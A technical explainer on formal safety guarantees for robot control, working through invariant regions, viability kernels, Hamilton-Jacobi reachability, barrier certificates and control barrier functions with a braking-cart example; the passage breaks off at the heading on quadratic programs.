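# Formal safety guarantees for robot control: invariant regions, recovery actions, worst cases and the cost of recovery

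## What a safety guarantee for a moving machine has to state

A formal safety guarantee for a robot is a mathematical proof that the machine will avoid a specified harm, such as a collision, as long as stated assumptions about the machine and its surroundings hold. The subject belongs to control theory, the branch of engineering that uses feedback to steer physical systems, and engineers have applied its methods to cars, aircraft, spacecraft, robot arms and walking robots. Interest has grown as neural networks and other software too complex to verify have taken over more of the driving and flying. Because physical machines have momentum and their motors and brakes have limited strength, a bad decision can become irreversible some time before anything visibly goes wrong.

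A cart rolls straight at a wall at 2 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². A body that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so the cart needs 4/4 = 1 metre. If it is 0.9 metres from the wall when the brakes come on fully, it hits the wall about 0.7 seconds later at roughly 0.6 m/s, and gentler braking makes the impact harder. A check that looks only for contact would pass the cart at 0.9 metres and at every point after that until it hits the wall.

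Roboticists call such a situation an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the concept, defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows, and says that a robot should never be in one. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* (2020) gives the example of a vehicle 2 metres from a wall at 100 km/h. The distance needed to stop grows with the square of the speed, and at 4 m/s the cart needs 4 metres. Near standstill, the inevitable collision states are almost the same as the collision states, so for a very slow machine it is nearly enough to check that there is no collision now. For a faster machine, that check does not guarantee that a collision can still be avoided, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

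### State, dynamics and constraints

The *state* x of a machine is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment. The cart needs two, its distance p from the wall and its speed v towards it. Distance alone would not do, since 0.9 metres is harmless at 1 m/s and hopeless at 2 m/s. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes:

dp/dt = −v,  dv/dt = u + w

Here u is the command, an acceleration that the controller chooses within the *command limits* −2 ≤ u ≤ 2. The *disturbance* w is whatever else pushes the cart. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) includes wind, motor wear and modeling error in this term. For a general machine, the rule is dx/dt = f(x, u, w).

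The *constraint set* C contains the states in which nothing forbidden is happening now. For the cart, that means p ≥ 0. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. The state then has eight numbers, and C contains every state in which the aircraft are at least that far apart, including those in which the rear aircraft is closing too fast to turn away in time.

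So a guarantee needs a smaller set, an *invariant region* R inside C, which the machine never leaves once inside. The cart's region is p ≥ v²/4 while it approaches the wall. Hobbs and colleagues stress that a region is invariant only under a given controller, and that its size and shape depend on that controller. If the cart only ever brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 2 metres rather than 1 to stop from 2 m/s, so the region shrinks even though the wall and the brakes are the same. The largest possible region for the cart follows from a line of school physics, but computing it for machines with many state variables is a research field of its own.

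The term "safe set" has different meanings in the literature. Hsu and colleagues and Hobbs's group reserve it for a region that the machine can stay in. Yu's textbook chapter, *Safety-Critical Control for Robots*, first uses it for the positions in which a robot arm is clear of an obstacle, which is a constraint set. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also uses "safe set" for the constraints and calls the region it certifies a "recovery tube".

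### The guarantee in one sentence

A complete guarantee has this form: from every state in the region, for every disturbance within the bound, the recovery action keeps the machine in the constraint set for all time and within the budget. The *recovery action* is a manoeuvre that engineers trust, in the cart's case full braking until it stands still. The *budget* is the limit on whatever the manoeuvre uses up, such as battery charge or propellant. In symbols, with W for the disturbances within the bound, π for the recovery action, E(t) for the resource spent by time t and B for the budget:

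for all x(0) ∈ R, all w with w(t) ∈ W, and all t ≥ 0:  x(t) ∈ C and E(t) ≤ B

where x(t) is the motion that results when π chooses every command, dx/dt = f(x, π(x), w).

The order of the quantifiers matters. Engineers must fix the policy π first, and it must then work against every disturbance. For example, a cart may be too close to a fork in its track to stop, with a gate that will close one of the two branches just after the cart enters one. Whichever branch the gate closes, the command to take the other branch would avoid it. But no policy avoids the gate in both cases, because the cart must choose before the gate moves. Hsu and colleagues write their condition in the strict order, with one policy against all disturbances. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) defines the doomed states as those in which some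 single disturbance makes every command fail. Read literally, that would count the cart at the fork as safe, since one command still works whichever branch the gate closes. The paper's definition of an invariant set avoids this problem by fixing the controller first. With a single fixed wall, the two orders give the same region.

To establish safety for all time, the proof shows that from any state in R the recovery action leads only to states in R. The same holds at every later step, so there is no need to check each moment separately. Since R lies inside C, the machine never enters a forbidden state. This works well for a fixed wall. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, which also deals with changing surroundings, reports that safety for all time is not achievable in general, but achieves it in two special cases.

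A limited energy budget makes it even harder to guarantee safety "for all time". A stopped cart can stay where it is without using energy, but a drone drains its battery while it hovers, so its recovery action cannot end in a hover.

### What each part does for the cart

Without the region, the guarantee is only a claim that the cart can brake for walls, which is true 1.5 metres from a wall but false at 0.9 metres.

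A guarantee has to state a recovery action as well as a region, because the region only identifies the states from which the machine can still be kept safe. At 1 metre and 2 m/s the cart can still stop, but if nothing applies the brakes, it coasts, and a tenth of a second later, at 0.8 metres, it can no longer stop in time. Hess and colleagues give a similar example of a vehicle that starts 8 metres from an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 3.6 metres to stop, so it starts well inside the region. Its controller always commands zero acceleration, as a learned controller might if it failed to react to the hazard, and without intervention the vehicle hits the obstacle after 1.3 seconds.

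The disturbance bound is easier to overlook. If the cart starts braking fully exactly 1 metre from the wall, but the floor slopes down towards the wall by a little over two degrees, gravity pushes the cart forward at 0.4 m/s². The net braking falls to 1.6 m/s², and the stopping distance rises to 1.25 metres. The cart hits the wall even though the proof for a level floor was correct. A delay before the brakes engage, or brakes weaker than their specification, would have the same effect. A designer can't cover every disturbance by leaving the bound out, because a steady push of more than 2 m/s² overpowers the brakes, and then even a parked cart is not safe. Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case, a model in which the disturbance alone determines the next state. Such a model fits every possible observation, but no guarantee follows from it.

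The budget matters if the cart has frictionless wheels and, instead of brakes, a gas jet of the same strength. A full stop takes one second of thrust. With gas for only three quarters of a second, the cart slows to 0.5 m/s and then drifts into the wall, whether it started 1 metre away or a hundred. The general definitions in Hsu's and Hess's surveys include a region, a controller and a disturbance bound, but no separate budget, so a designer who wants one has to build it into the state. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a spacecraft that must keep its distance from another one. Its fifth state variable is fuel, which falls whenever the thrusters fire, and an empty tank violates the constraints just as a close approach does.

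The one-sentence guarantee contains no claim about the *nominal controller*, the one that does the task. Berrueta and colleagues deliberately certify only the recovery mode, which leaves the nominal controller free to be aggressive, learned or experimental. They argue that a proof about the nominal controller would need an accurate model in the conditions where models are least accurate, such as when tyres are at the limit of their grip.

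### Proofs, test records and failure rates

Most public evidence about robot safety instead describes past performance. Waymo, the robotaxi company, publishes one of the largest test records: 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence about how the cars have performed, but Waymo classes it as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its system is ready. The crash rate also holds only for the conditions in which the cars drove those miles. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads.

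A short calculation gives the amount of testing needed to demonstrate a low failure rate. If failures occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than r, that chance must fall to 5%, which takes about n = 3/r miles without a failure. American human drivers cause roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and demonstrating that rate would take 275 million miles without a death, a figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *Driving to Safety*, by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, called such distances an impossible proposition for a fleet that had yet to go on sale. Waymo has now driven nearly that far, but in service rather than before release.

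The target is harder in commercial aviation, where the standard cited by Hobbs and colleagues counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by the same arithmetic would take three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the level of reliability that life-critical software needs.

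A proof using the inequality p ≥ v²/4 covers infinitely many combinations of distance and speed at once, including those no test driver will ever try, and it requires no test miles. But it covers them only in the model, which assumes a limit on how steep the floor is. If the real floor is steeper, the cart can hit the wall even though the theorem remains true. Test results don't depend on that assumption for the floors tested, because the cart ran on the real floors.

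A guarantee can also be probabilistic. It then states that, under an assumed distribution of disturbances, the machine stays in C for all time with probability at least 1 − δ, rather than for every disturbance within the bound. Unless δ is zero, the machine may crash even when every assumption is correct. Hsu and colleagues find this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are more worried about cars, where a rare, extreme event that a statistical assessment misses may be the one that matters.

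Hsu's group argue that a formal guarantee only establishes conditions under which a specified class of failures will not occur, and that it is a fundamental misinterpretation to object that such guarantees chase "absolute safety", an impossible standard. That seems right, but the guarantee then depends on whether its conditions hold. The survey by Hess and colleagues shows where these conditions enter the calculation in industrial safety standards, which multiply four factors: how often hazardous behaviour occurs, how likely it is to lead to a critical event, how likely that event is to prove uncontrollable, and how likely severe harm is in that case. A proof reduces the third factor to zero if the model, the disturbance bound and the measurements are all exactly right. Hess's group acknowledge that they never quite are, so in practice the factor falls without reaching zero, and somebody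 still has to identify the hazards first.

### The safety filter

The guarantee holds for states in the region, so something has to keep the machine there while the nominal controller performs its task. This is usually a *safety filter*, which sits between the nominal controller and the motors, checks each command, and changes or replaces it when safety requires. The filter consists of a monitor, a scheme for intervening, and a fallback strategy, which is the recovery action.

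Suppose a filter on the cart runs ten times a second. The cart is 1.25 metres from the wall at 2 m/s, and the nominal controller commands it to coast. After a tenth of a second of coasting the cart would be 1.05 metres from the wall, which is more than the 1 metre it needs to stop, so the filter passes the command. One cycle later the same command would take the cart to 0.85 metres, too close to stop in time. The filter discards the command and brakes, and the cart comes to rest 5 centimetres from the wall. Before passing each command, the filter only has to check that braking would still work afterwards, whatever the controller's reason for the command. If there are disturbances, it must check this for every state that the cart might reach by the next cycle.

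The nominal controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

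The filter's proof does not depend on the nominal controller, so engineers need not repeat it when they retrain or replace that controller. A test record, strictly speaking, applies only to the software that was tested, so engineers have to start testing again when the software changes.

How much a filter reduces performance depends on its region. The larger the region, the less often the filter has to intervene. Hsu and colleagues note that the states in which a robot stands still, clear of all obstacles, form a valid region, but a robot confined to it would never move. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. On the cart, a region that required three metres more than the stopping distance would be as safe as p ≥ v²/4, but the cart could not use the last three metres of floor.

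## The invariant region and how it is computed

An invariant region, also called *forward invariant*, is specific to one controller. Before choosing a controller, an engineer needs to know what any controller could achieve. A set is *controlled invariant* if, from each state in it, some sequence of allowed commands keeps the machine in the set forever.

The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, since a machine that starts in either set can use the commands that keep it there. The union of all the controlled invariant sets inside the constraint set C is therefore the largest one. This set is the *viability kernel*, which *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls the "maximal safe set". From a state outside the kernel, every sequence of commands eventually breaks a constraint. If the constraints forbid collisions,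 the states outside the kernel are the inevitable collision states.

A method that computes regions must return a set that is itself controlled invariant, because lying inside the kernel is not enough for a guarantee. For example, every cart between 1 and 3 metres from the wall, moving towards it at between 1 and 2 m/s, can still stop in time. But no cart can remain in that set, because it must either slow below 1 m/s or pass the 1-metre mark. A controlled invariant set smaller than the kernel only reduces performance, but if the computed set includes states outside the kernel, the machine can crash from states that the safety filter counts as safe.

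### Nagumo's boundary condition

Checking invariance directly from the definition would require following every motion forever. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo proved that checking velocities on the region's boundary is enough. Menner and Lavretsky published his German paper in English as *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024).

Take a closed set K and dynamics dx/dt = f(x) with f continuous. Nagumo's first theorem states that a motion can continue within K from every state of K if and only if the following holds at each state x of K: for every ε > 0, K contains a state x₁ and there is a time step t < ε with |(x₁ − x)/t − f(x)| < ε. In other words, the velocity f(x) points into K or along its edge. In the interior this is always true, so only the boundary needs checking. If K is the set where a smooth function h is non-negative, and the gradient ∇h (the vector of h's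 rates of change in each state variable) is not zero on the boundary, the condition becomes

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

For a machine that takes commands, at each boundary state x some allowed command u must satisfy ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ 0. The left side is dh/dt, the rate at which h changes as the machine moves.

For a cart that approaches the wall with a maximum braking rate a, take h = p − v²/(2a). Then

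dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u,

which is zero for u = −a and negative for any weaker braking. So on the boundary exactly one command works, and it moves the cart along the boundary until it stops at the wall. With a = 2, a cart at 1 metre and 2 m/s that brakes at only 1 m/s² has dh/dt = −2 + 1 = −1, and it leaves the region at once. For a cart that rolls away from the wall, the boundary is p = 0, and there dp/dt = −v is positive whatever the command. The region therefore passes Nagumo's test everywhere. It is also the largest region that does, because a cart with p < v²/(2a) hits the wall even under full braking. The set of states with distance at least v²/(2a) is thus the kernel for approaching carts, and every retreating cart with p ≥ 0 belongs to it as well.

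The constraint set p ≥ 0 fails the same test. With h = p, the rate of change of h is −v, which is negative whenever the cart is approaching. This rate does not contain u because the brakes change the position only by changing the speed.

The test can pass a region that is not invariant. Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, give the example h = x³ with dx/dt = −1. The state moves steadily left and crosses zero, yet the inequality holds at the boundary, only because the gradient vanishes there and makes ∇h · f = −3x² zero. They instead require dh/dt ≥ −μ(h) at every state, where μ must be such that a quantity w with dw/dt = −μ(w) cannot start at zero and become negative. In the example μ(w) = 3w^(2/3), which allows w = −t³, so the stricter test rejects the region.

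Nagumo's first theorem guarantees only that at least one motion stays in the set. If dx/dt = 2√|x|, a state at zero may stay there forever, but it may also follow x = t², which satisfies the same equation and leaves the set x ≤ 0. Nagumo excluded such cases in a later theorem by limiting how sharply f may change between nearby states, and most robot models meet that limit.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

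Nagumo's condition can test a region only after somebody has proposed one. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the kernel itself from the dynamics, the command limits and a function ℓ(x) that is non-negative on C and negative outside it. For the cart, ℓ is simply the distance p. The method looks for the value function

V(x, t) = sup over commands of min ℓ(x(s)) for t ≤ s ≤ T,

the smallest margin the machine will have between now and a final time T if it uses the best possible commands. Without a disturbance, V solves an equation that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, write as

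0 = min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, t),  ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) },  with V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

At every state, at least one of the two terms is zero and neither is negative. If the first is zero, the tightest moment is now. If the second is zero, the tightest moment is still to come, and V stays constant while the machine follows the best commands towards it. (Treating the disturbance as an opponent adds a minimum over w inside the maximum.)

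Once T is far enough away, V no longer depends on t. While the cart approaches, its value function is then V = p − v²/4, the distance left after a full stop. The gradient is (1, −v/2), so the second term is the maximum of −v − (v/2)u over −2 ≤ u ≤ 2. This maximum is zero, reached at u = −2. The first term is v²/4, which is not negative, so the equation holds. When the cart rolls away, V = p. The kernel is the set where V ≥ 0, as in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026). Lee and colleagues require V > 0 because they already count ℓ = 0 as a failure.

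If the final time T is too close, V can be positive even where a collision is already inevitable. For example, a cart at 2 m/s that brakes fully covers 0.75 metres in the first half second, so with T half a second away, V is positive at 0.8 metres, although the cart cannot stop in that distance. For carts no faster than 2 m/s, V stops changing once T is at least one second away, because none of them needs longer than that to stop. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) therefore uses only the converged function.

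The method also gives a recovery action, since the command that maximises ∇V · f(x, u) is the best evasive command at x. For an approaching cart, that command is full braking. In exact arithmetic the region is not conservative, because it is the kernel itself, but it is difficult to compute for more than a few state variables.

Standard solvers store V on a grid and step backwards from T. With 100 grid points per state variable, the cart needs 10⁴ cells, and a machine with six state variables needs 10¹². At four bytes per cell, that is 40 kilobytes and 4 terabytes. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a pursuit problem with four state variables on one workstation graphics card with 20 gigabytes of memory. The solution took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable, or about 920,000 cells, and 0.22 seconds with 51 points,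 or 6.8 million cells. At the latter speed per cell, 10¹² cells would take about nine hours and need a card with 200 times the memory. Finer grids also need shorter time steps, which would add to the time. Weekly and Bayen conclude that their solver does not change the exponential growth and that other tools are still the right ones for more than four state variables. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance* puts the usual limit for grids slightly higher, at fewer than six.

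Within that limit, the gain in speed is useful because a value function applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. The robot needs a new value function if a box moves. Earlier systems computed the region in advance, typically over minutes or hours, and then looked up values while driving. A robot with a small model can recompute its region in 16 milliseconds, which is fast enough to do while it moves.

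A grid also introduces errors. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), the usual algorithms for viability kernels have guarantees only as the grid spacing approaches zero, and at any finite spacing they may classify unsafe states as safe. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, measured the effect on a model of two aircraft with three state variables. With a cell size of 1.1 and a collision radius of 1, the grid solver found only 51% of the unsafe volume that it found on its finest grid. It found 90% with cells a third as large and 95% with cells a ninth as large. Two good solvers can also disagree on the same grid. Weekly and Bayen's unsafe set for the pursuit problem was at first 7% smaller than that of a standard library, because the programs treated the edges of the grid and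 the numerical smoothing differently. Aligning those choices reduced the difference to below 1%.

A grid solution contains numerical error, so a plot of it does not by itself prove that a region is safe. A designer can add a margin for the grid error, or use a method like the one in *A Quantitative Approach*, which overestimates the unsafe set at any resolution. Lee and colleagues replace the grid with neural networks and handle systems with 13 and 40 state variables, but they acknowledge that approximation errors can make unsafe states look safe.

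### Barrier certificates and sums of squares

Safety can be proved without finding the kernel. It is enough to find one function whose zero level separates the machine's starting states from the unsafe ones and can be crossed in only one direction. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) gives the standard definition. For a system dx/dt = f(x), where f includes the controller, a *barrier certificate* is a differentiable function h that is non-negative on the starting set and never positive on the unsafe set, with ∇h · f > 0 wherever h = 0. These conditions can be checked without simulating the system's motion.

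A small example comes from Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Characterization of Safety and Conditional Invariance for Nonlinear Systems*. The state has two numbers, with dx₁/dt = −10x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁. It starts somewhere in the unit disc and must never reach x₂ > 2. The disc is not invariant, since x₁ can grow to more than 3. Nor is the set x₂ ≤ 2, because a state on its edge with x₁ > 0 moves straight out. Now take h = 1 − x₁²/10 − x₂². It is non-negative on the disc, and h ≥ 0 implies |x₂| ≤ 1. Its rate of change is

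dh/dt = −(x₁/5)(−10x₂) − 2x₂x₁ = 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂ = 0,

so the state stays on its ellipse for ever. Because the rate is zero rather than positive, this h satisfies a variant of the definition, in which dh/dt must be non-negative everywhere rather than strictly positive on the boundary.

For larger systems a computer has to find h. *Sum-of-squares programming* does this for polynomial dynamics. The expression x² − 2xy + 2y² can never be negative, because it equals (x − y)² + y², and a program can search for such a decomposition. To prove the boundary condition, it looks for polynomials h and λ and a small number ε > 0 such that

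∇h · f − λh − ε

is a sum of squares. Where h = 0, the middle term vanishes, leaving ∇h · f ≥ ε. Similar expressions cover the conditions on the starting and unsafe sets. The program writes each polynomial as zᵀQz, where z lists products of the state variables, and looks for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues, which is a task for standard optimisation software. Because h and λ are both unknown and multiply each other, the program usually fixes one, solves for the other and then swaps, which can leave it stuck short of a solution.

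The user supplies the dynamics, the two sets and a maximum degree. If the search succeeds, the resulting inequality covers every state, not just grid points, but it still needs an exact check because the solver makes rounding errors. If the search fails, the user learns nothing about safety, because a higher degree might have worked. In this respect the method is safer than a coarse grid, which can return a wrong region instead of failing.

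The method is conservative because a polynomial cannot always match the kernel's shape. The polynomial p − v²/4 describes the cart's kernel exactly when the cart is approaching the wall, but it excludes safe states when the cart is moving away, such as a cart half a metre from the wall that is rolling away at 2 m/s. A polynomial excludes more safe states when the kernel has several obstacles and sharp corners. Liu and Mallada add that the amount of computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables, and the search becomes even harder if the program has to find a controller along with h.

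### Ellipsoids and polytopes for linear models

If the model is linear, dx/dt = Ax, finding an invariant region can take much less computation. An ellipsoid is the set where xᵀPx ≤ 1 for a positive definite matrix P. Nagumo's condition for the ellipsoid is xᵀPAx ≤ 0 for all x, which holds exactly when AᵀP + PA has no positive eigenvalue. The software takes A and the constraints and returns P, which has only 21 independent entries for six state variables.

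Suppose a linear controller parks the cart 1 metre from the wall. Let e = p − 1 and u = e − v. Then de/dt = −v and dv/dt = e − v, and for P equal to the identity matrix, AᵀP + PA has eigenvalues 0 and −2. The disc e² + v² ≤ 1 is therefore invariant. Within it, |e| ≤ 1, so the cart never goes past the wall, and the command never exceeds √2, within the limit of 2. But the disc allows at most 1 m/s at 1 metre, where the kernel allows 2 m/s, and it excludes every state more than 2 metres from the wall. Other gains and ellipses would do somewhat better, but no ellipse can fill the kernel, because its edges include a parabola and a straight line.

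A *polytope*, a region with flat faces, can follow the kernel more closely. For a linear model with convex command limits, designers only need to find a suitable command at each corner, because a mixture of the corner commands then works at every point in between. On the cart, N straight edges of equal width in speed can replace the curve p = v²/4 between 0 and 2 m/s. For full braking to keep the cart inside, each edge must be at least as steep as the parabola is at the edge's faster end. The required distance at 2 m/s is then 1 + 1/N metres, which is 2 metres with one edge, 1.5 with two and 1.1 with ten. Extra faces therefore recover the lost floor, but in higher dimensions their number can grow very quickly. Designers can also start from the whole constraint set, remove the states from which no command leads back into the set in one time step, and repeat with the remaining set until nothing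 changes. If the procedure stops, the result is the kernel of the discrete-time model.

The next table compares how the three calculations grow. The sum-of-squares column gives the number of rows of Q for a polynomial of degree eight.

| State variables | Grid cells, 100 points per variable | Rows of Q, degree eight | Unknowns in an ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 70 | 10 |
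| 6 | 10¹² | 210 | 21 |
| 13 | 10²⁶ | 2,380 | 91 |

The ellipsoid relies on a linear model, a restriction that the table does not show. Few robots are linear outside a small range of angles and speeds, so the proof covers a real robot only if the disturbance bound includes everything the linear model leaves out. *Set Invariance and Constrained Control* describes such robust invariant sets as the way to keep uncertain linear systems within their constraints.

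### Which safe systems have a barrier function

A search for a certificate can fail because the system is safe but has no barrier function. A safe system always has an invariant region, which consists of all the states it can reach from its starting set, but there may be no continuous function that certifies that region.

Maghenem and Sanfelice, in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, give an example of a safe system in the plane for which no continuous function h is non-negative on the starting set, negative on the unsafe states and never decreasing along a motion. In polar coordinates the dynamics are dr/dt = r² sin²(1/r) and dθ/dt = 1. The starting set is the origin alone and every other state is unsafe. The system is safe because the origin does not move. The state circles the origin forever at radii 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on, and between two neighbouring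 circles it spirals outwards from the inner one towards the outer one. If h never decreases along a motion, it cannot fall from one circle to the next larger one. The circles lie arbitrarily close to the origin, where h is at least zero, so by continuity h must be at least zero on every circle. This contradicts the requirement that h be negative on the unsafe states.

This system is safe only without disturbances, since the slightest push moves the state off the origin. Ratschan's theorem excludes such cases by requiring the system to be robustly safe, meaning that it remains safe when its velocity is wrong by up to some ε > 0 at every moment. A barrier certificate exists if the system is robustly safe, its safe set is bounded, and the starting and unsafe sets do not touch. To construct the certificate, Ratschan takes the set of all states that the system can reach with velocity errors up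 to ε. He assigns each state near the boundary of this set the time since the motion through that state crossed the boundary, or minus the time until it crosses. This function rises by one second per second along the motion, so its rate of change is positive on the boundary, and a slightly smoothed version of it is the certificate. *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Ghanbarpour, 2022) extends the result to unbounded safe sets and to systems in which several motions can start from one state.

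Nearly every system that stays safe when its model is imperfect has a barrier function. This covers most of what engineers need, since no one should certify a machine that is safe only when its model is perfect. Maghenem and Sanfelice prove that even these fragile systems have a barrier function if it may also depend on time. However, none of these theorems makes the function easy to find or guarantees that it is a polynomial of low degree. Ratschan's construction starts from the reachable set, which certificates are supposed to save engineers from computing.

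A machine that takes commands needs a control barrier function, whose rate of decrease the controller must limit. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, start from a known result for closed and bounded safe sets. If the function h that defines such a set has a non-zero gradient on the boundary, then h is a control barrier function, so the remaining task is to find the set. For unbounded sets, they show that one function describing the set may be a control barrier function while another is not. They also construct a system in which every state has a suitable command, but the suitable commands fall into two separate groups, so any controller has to jump from one group to the other somewhere. Their proof of safety assumes a controller without such jumps, which the existence of a control barrier function does not guarantee.

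### Recurrent barrier functions

A single boundary state with the wrong velocity stops a set from being invariant. Liu and Mallada relax this requirement by calling a set S *τ-recurrent* if, from every state in S, some sequence of commands keeps returning the machine to S and never leaves it outside for longer than τ seconds. The unit disc in the example with the ellipses is not invariant, but every motion that starts in it crosses the line x₁ = 0 inside the disc about once a second. The disc is therefore recurrent with τ = 1 second, and one can establish this by simulation without finding the ellipse.

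A recurrent control barrier function h must satisfy, at every state x in and slightly around S, for some sequence of commands,

max over 0 < t ≤ τ of e^(γt) h(x(t)) ≥ h(x),

where γ is a positive rate, which may differ inside and outside S. From inside S, the machine may leave but has to be back within τ. From just outside, it has to come closer. The main gain is that h needs no clever design. Under mild conditions, the distance to the edge of S, positive inside and negative outside, will do. S may consist of separate pieces, and the velocity may point outwards on its boundary.

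To rule out a collision during an excursion, Liu and Mallada require that from every state in S, at least one sequence of commands avoids a collision for time τ. Their conclusion that any commands that keep returning the machine to S are safe does not follow as stated. A counterexample is a point that can move along a line at up to 1 m/s, with a 20-centimetre obstacle between two halves of S. The point can always stand still, so S meets the requirement, but it can also drive through the obstacle and be back in S well within a second. The proof needs a single sequence of commands that both avoids the obstacle and returns to S, but the paper's algorithm checks avoidance and return separately, so a different sequence could pass each check. The gap does not affect systems without commands, and requiring the same sequence to pass both checks would close it.

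The algorithm divides the state space into cells and simulates motions from the centre of each. Two motions that start within a distance r of each other and receive the same commands are at most r·e^(Lt) apart after t seconds, where L measures how fast nearby states can move apart. If the simulated motion always clears the obstacle by more than this distance, every motion from the cell under the same commands avoids the obstacle. The algorithm splits cells it cannot classify into smaller ones, and counts those still undecided at the finest resolution as unsafe. The required clearance grows exponentially with t. With L = 1 per second, a cell of radius 10 centimetres needs a clearance of 27 centimetres after one second and 2 metres after three.

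On the aircraft problem, with τ = 1 second and 3,000 sampled command sequences per cell, the algorithm's unsafe region contained the whole reference region at every resolution. The grid solver had missed half of the reference region at the coarsest resolution. At the finest resolution, the algorithm took 20 seconds and the grid solver took 84. This speed advantage may not last, since Weekly and Bayen's program runs 6 to 17 times as fast as the same grid library in single precision. The more lasting advantage is that coarse cells make the algorithm's answer conservative rather than wrong, provided that the same commands pass both checks.

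In return, the method gives up floor space that the kernel would allow. Reducing τ shrinks this loss but increases the computing time roughly exponentially, and Liu and Mallada have no formula that links the number of samples to the remaining error. A safety filter also becomes harder to build. With an invariant region, the filter only has to check the machine's current state. But a machine outside a recurrent set S may be on its way back or in trouble, so the filter also has to track the manoeuvre in progress. The states along all the safe returning motions do form a controlled invariant set, but the method never has to construct it explicitly.

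## Control barrier functions

Nagumo's condition restricts the machine only on the boundary of its region. A safety filter that applied it literally would pass every command until the cart had exactly its stopping distance left, then brake fully. A *control barrier function* (CBF) extends the restriction to the whole region, so the speed at which the machine may approach the boundary falls as it gets closer. Singletary (2022), in *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, says control theorists adopted the method rapidly. Real-world implementations are less common, which Singletary says is because the method needs a very accurate model and the functions are difficult to formulate properly.

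### The condition and its proof

Most of this literature assumes that the command enters the dynamics linearly, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, as it does for the cart. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call h a CBF for the region h ≥ 0 if, at every state in and around that region, some allowed command u satisfies

dh/dt = ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is to multiply h by a positive constant, also written α. Under the condition, h can then decrease at a rate of at most αh. On the boundary h is zero, so it cannot decrease, which is Nagumo's condition.

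The proof for this simple choice takes two lines. If dh/dt ≥ −αh at every moment, then

d/dt (e^(αt) h) = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0,

so e^(αt)h never decreases, and h(t) ≥ e^(−αt) h(0). A machine that starts with h(0) ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0 for all time.

The same inequality also brings a machine back to the region if it starts slightly outside, because a negative h must then rise towards zero. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, since noise and modelling errors can push a real machine out of its region. But it works only if the actuators have spare strength. For a cart that approaches the wall, the region p ≥ v²/4 is already the largest possible, and outside it the condition requires more braking than the brakes can deliver.

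The first functions called "control barrier functions" had to meet a stricter condition. They required a command with dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout, as one variant of the barrier certificate does, so a machine could never move closer to the boundary. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, illustrate how restrictive this is with the system dx/dt = −x and the region x ≥ 0. The state decays towards zero and never crosses it, yet no suitable h satisfies dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, because every motion approaches the boundary. With h = x, dh/dt is exactly −h, so the newer condition holds with α = 1.

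Ames and colleagues find the special case dh/dt ≥ −h in earlier work on viability theory. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada combined a barrier condition with real-time optimisation in *Control barrier function based quadratic programs with application to adaptive cruise control* (2014). Their first barriers grew to infinity at the boundary. With Xu, they refined the approach in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), and the form used today, in which h is zero on the boundary, has the advantage of still making sense when the machine is outside it.

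### The quadratic program

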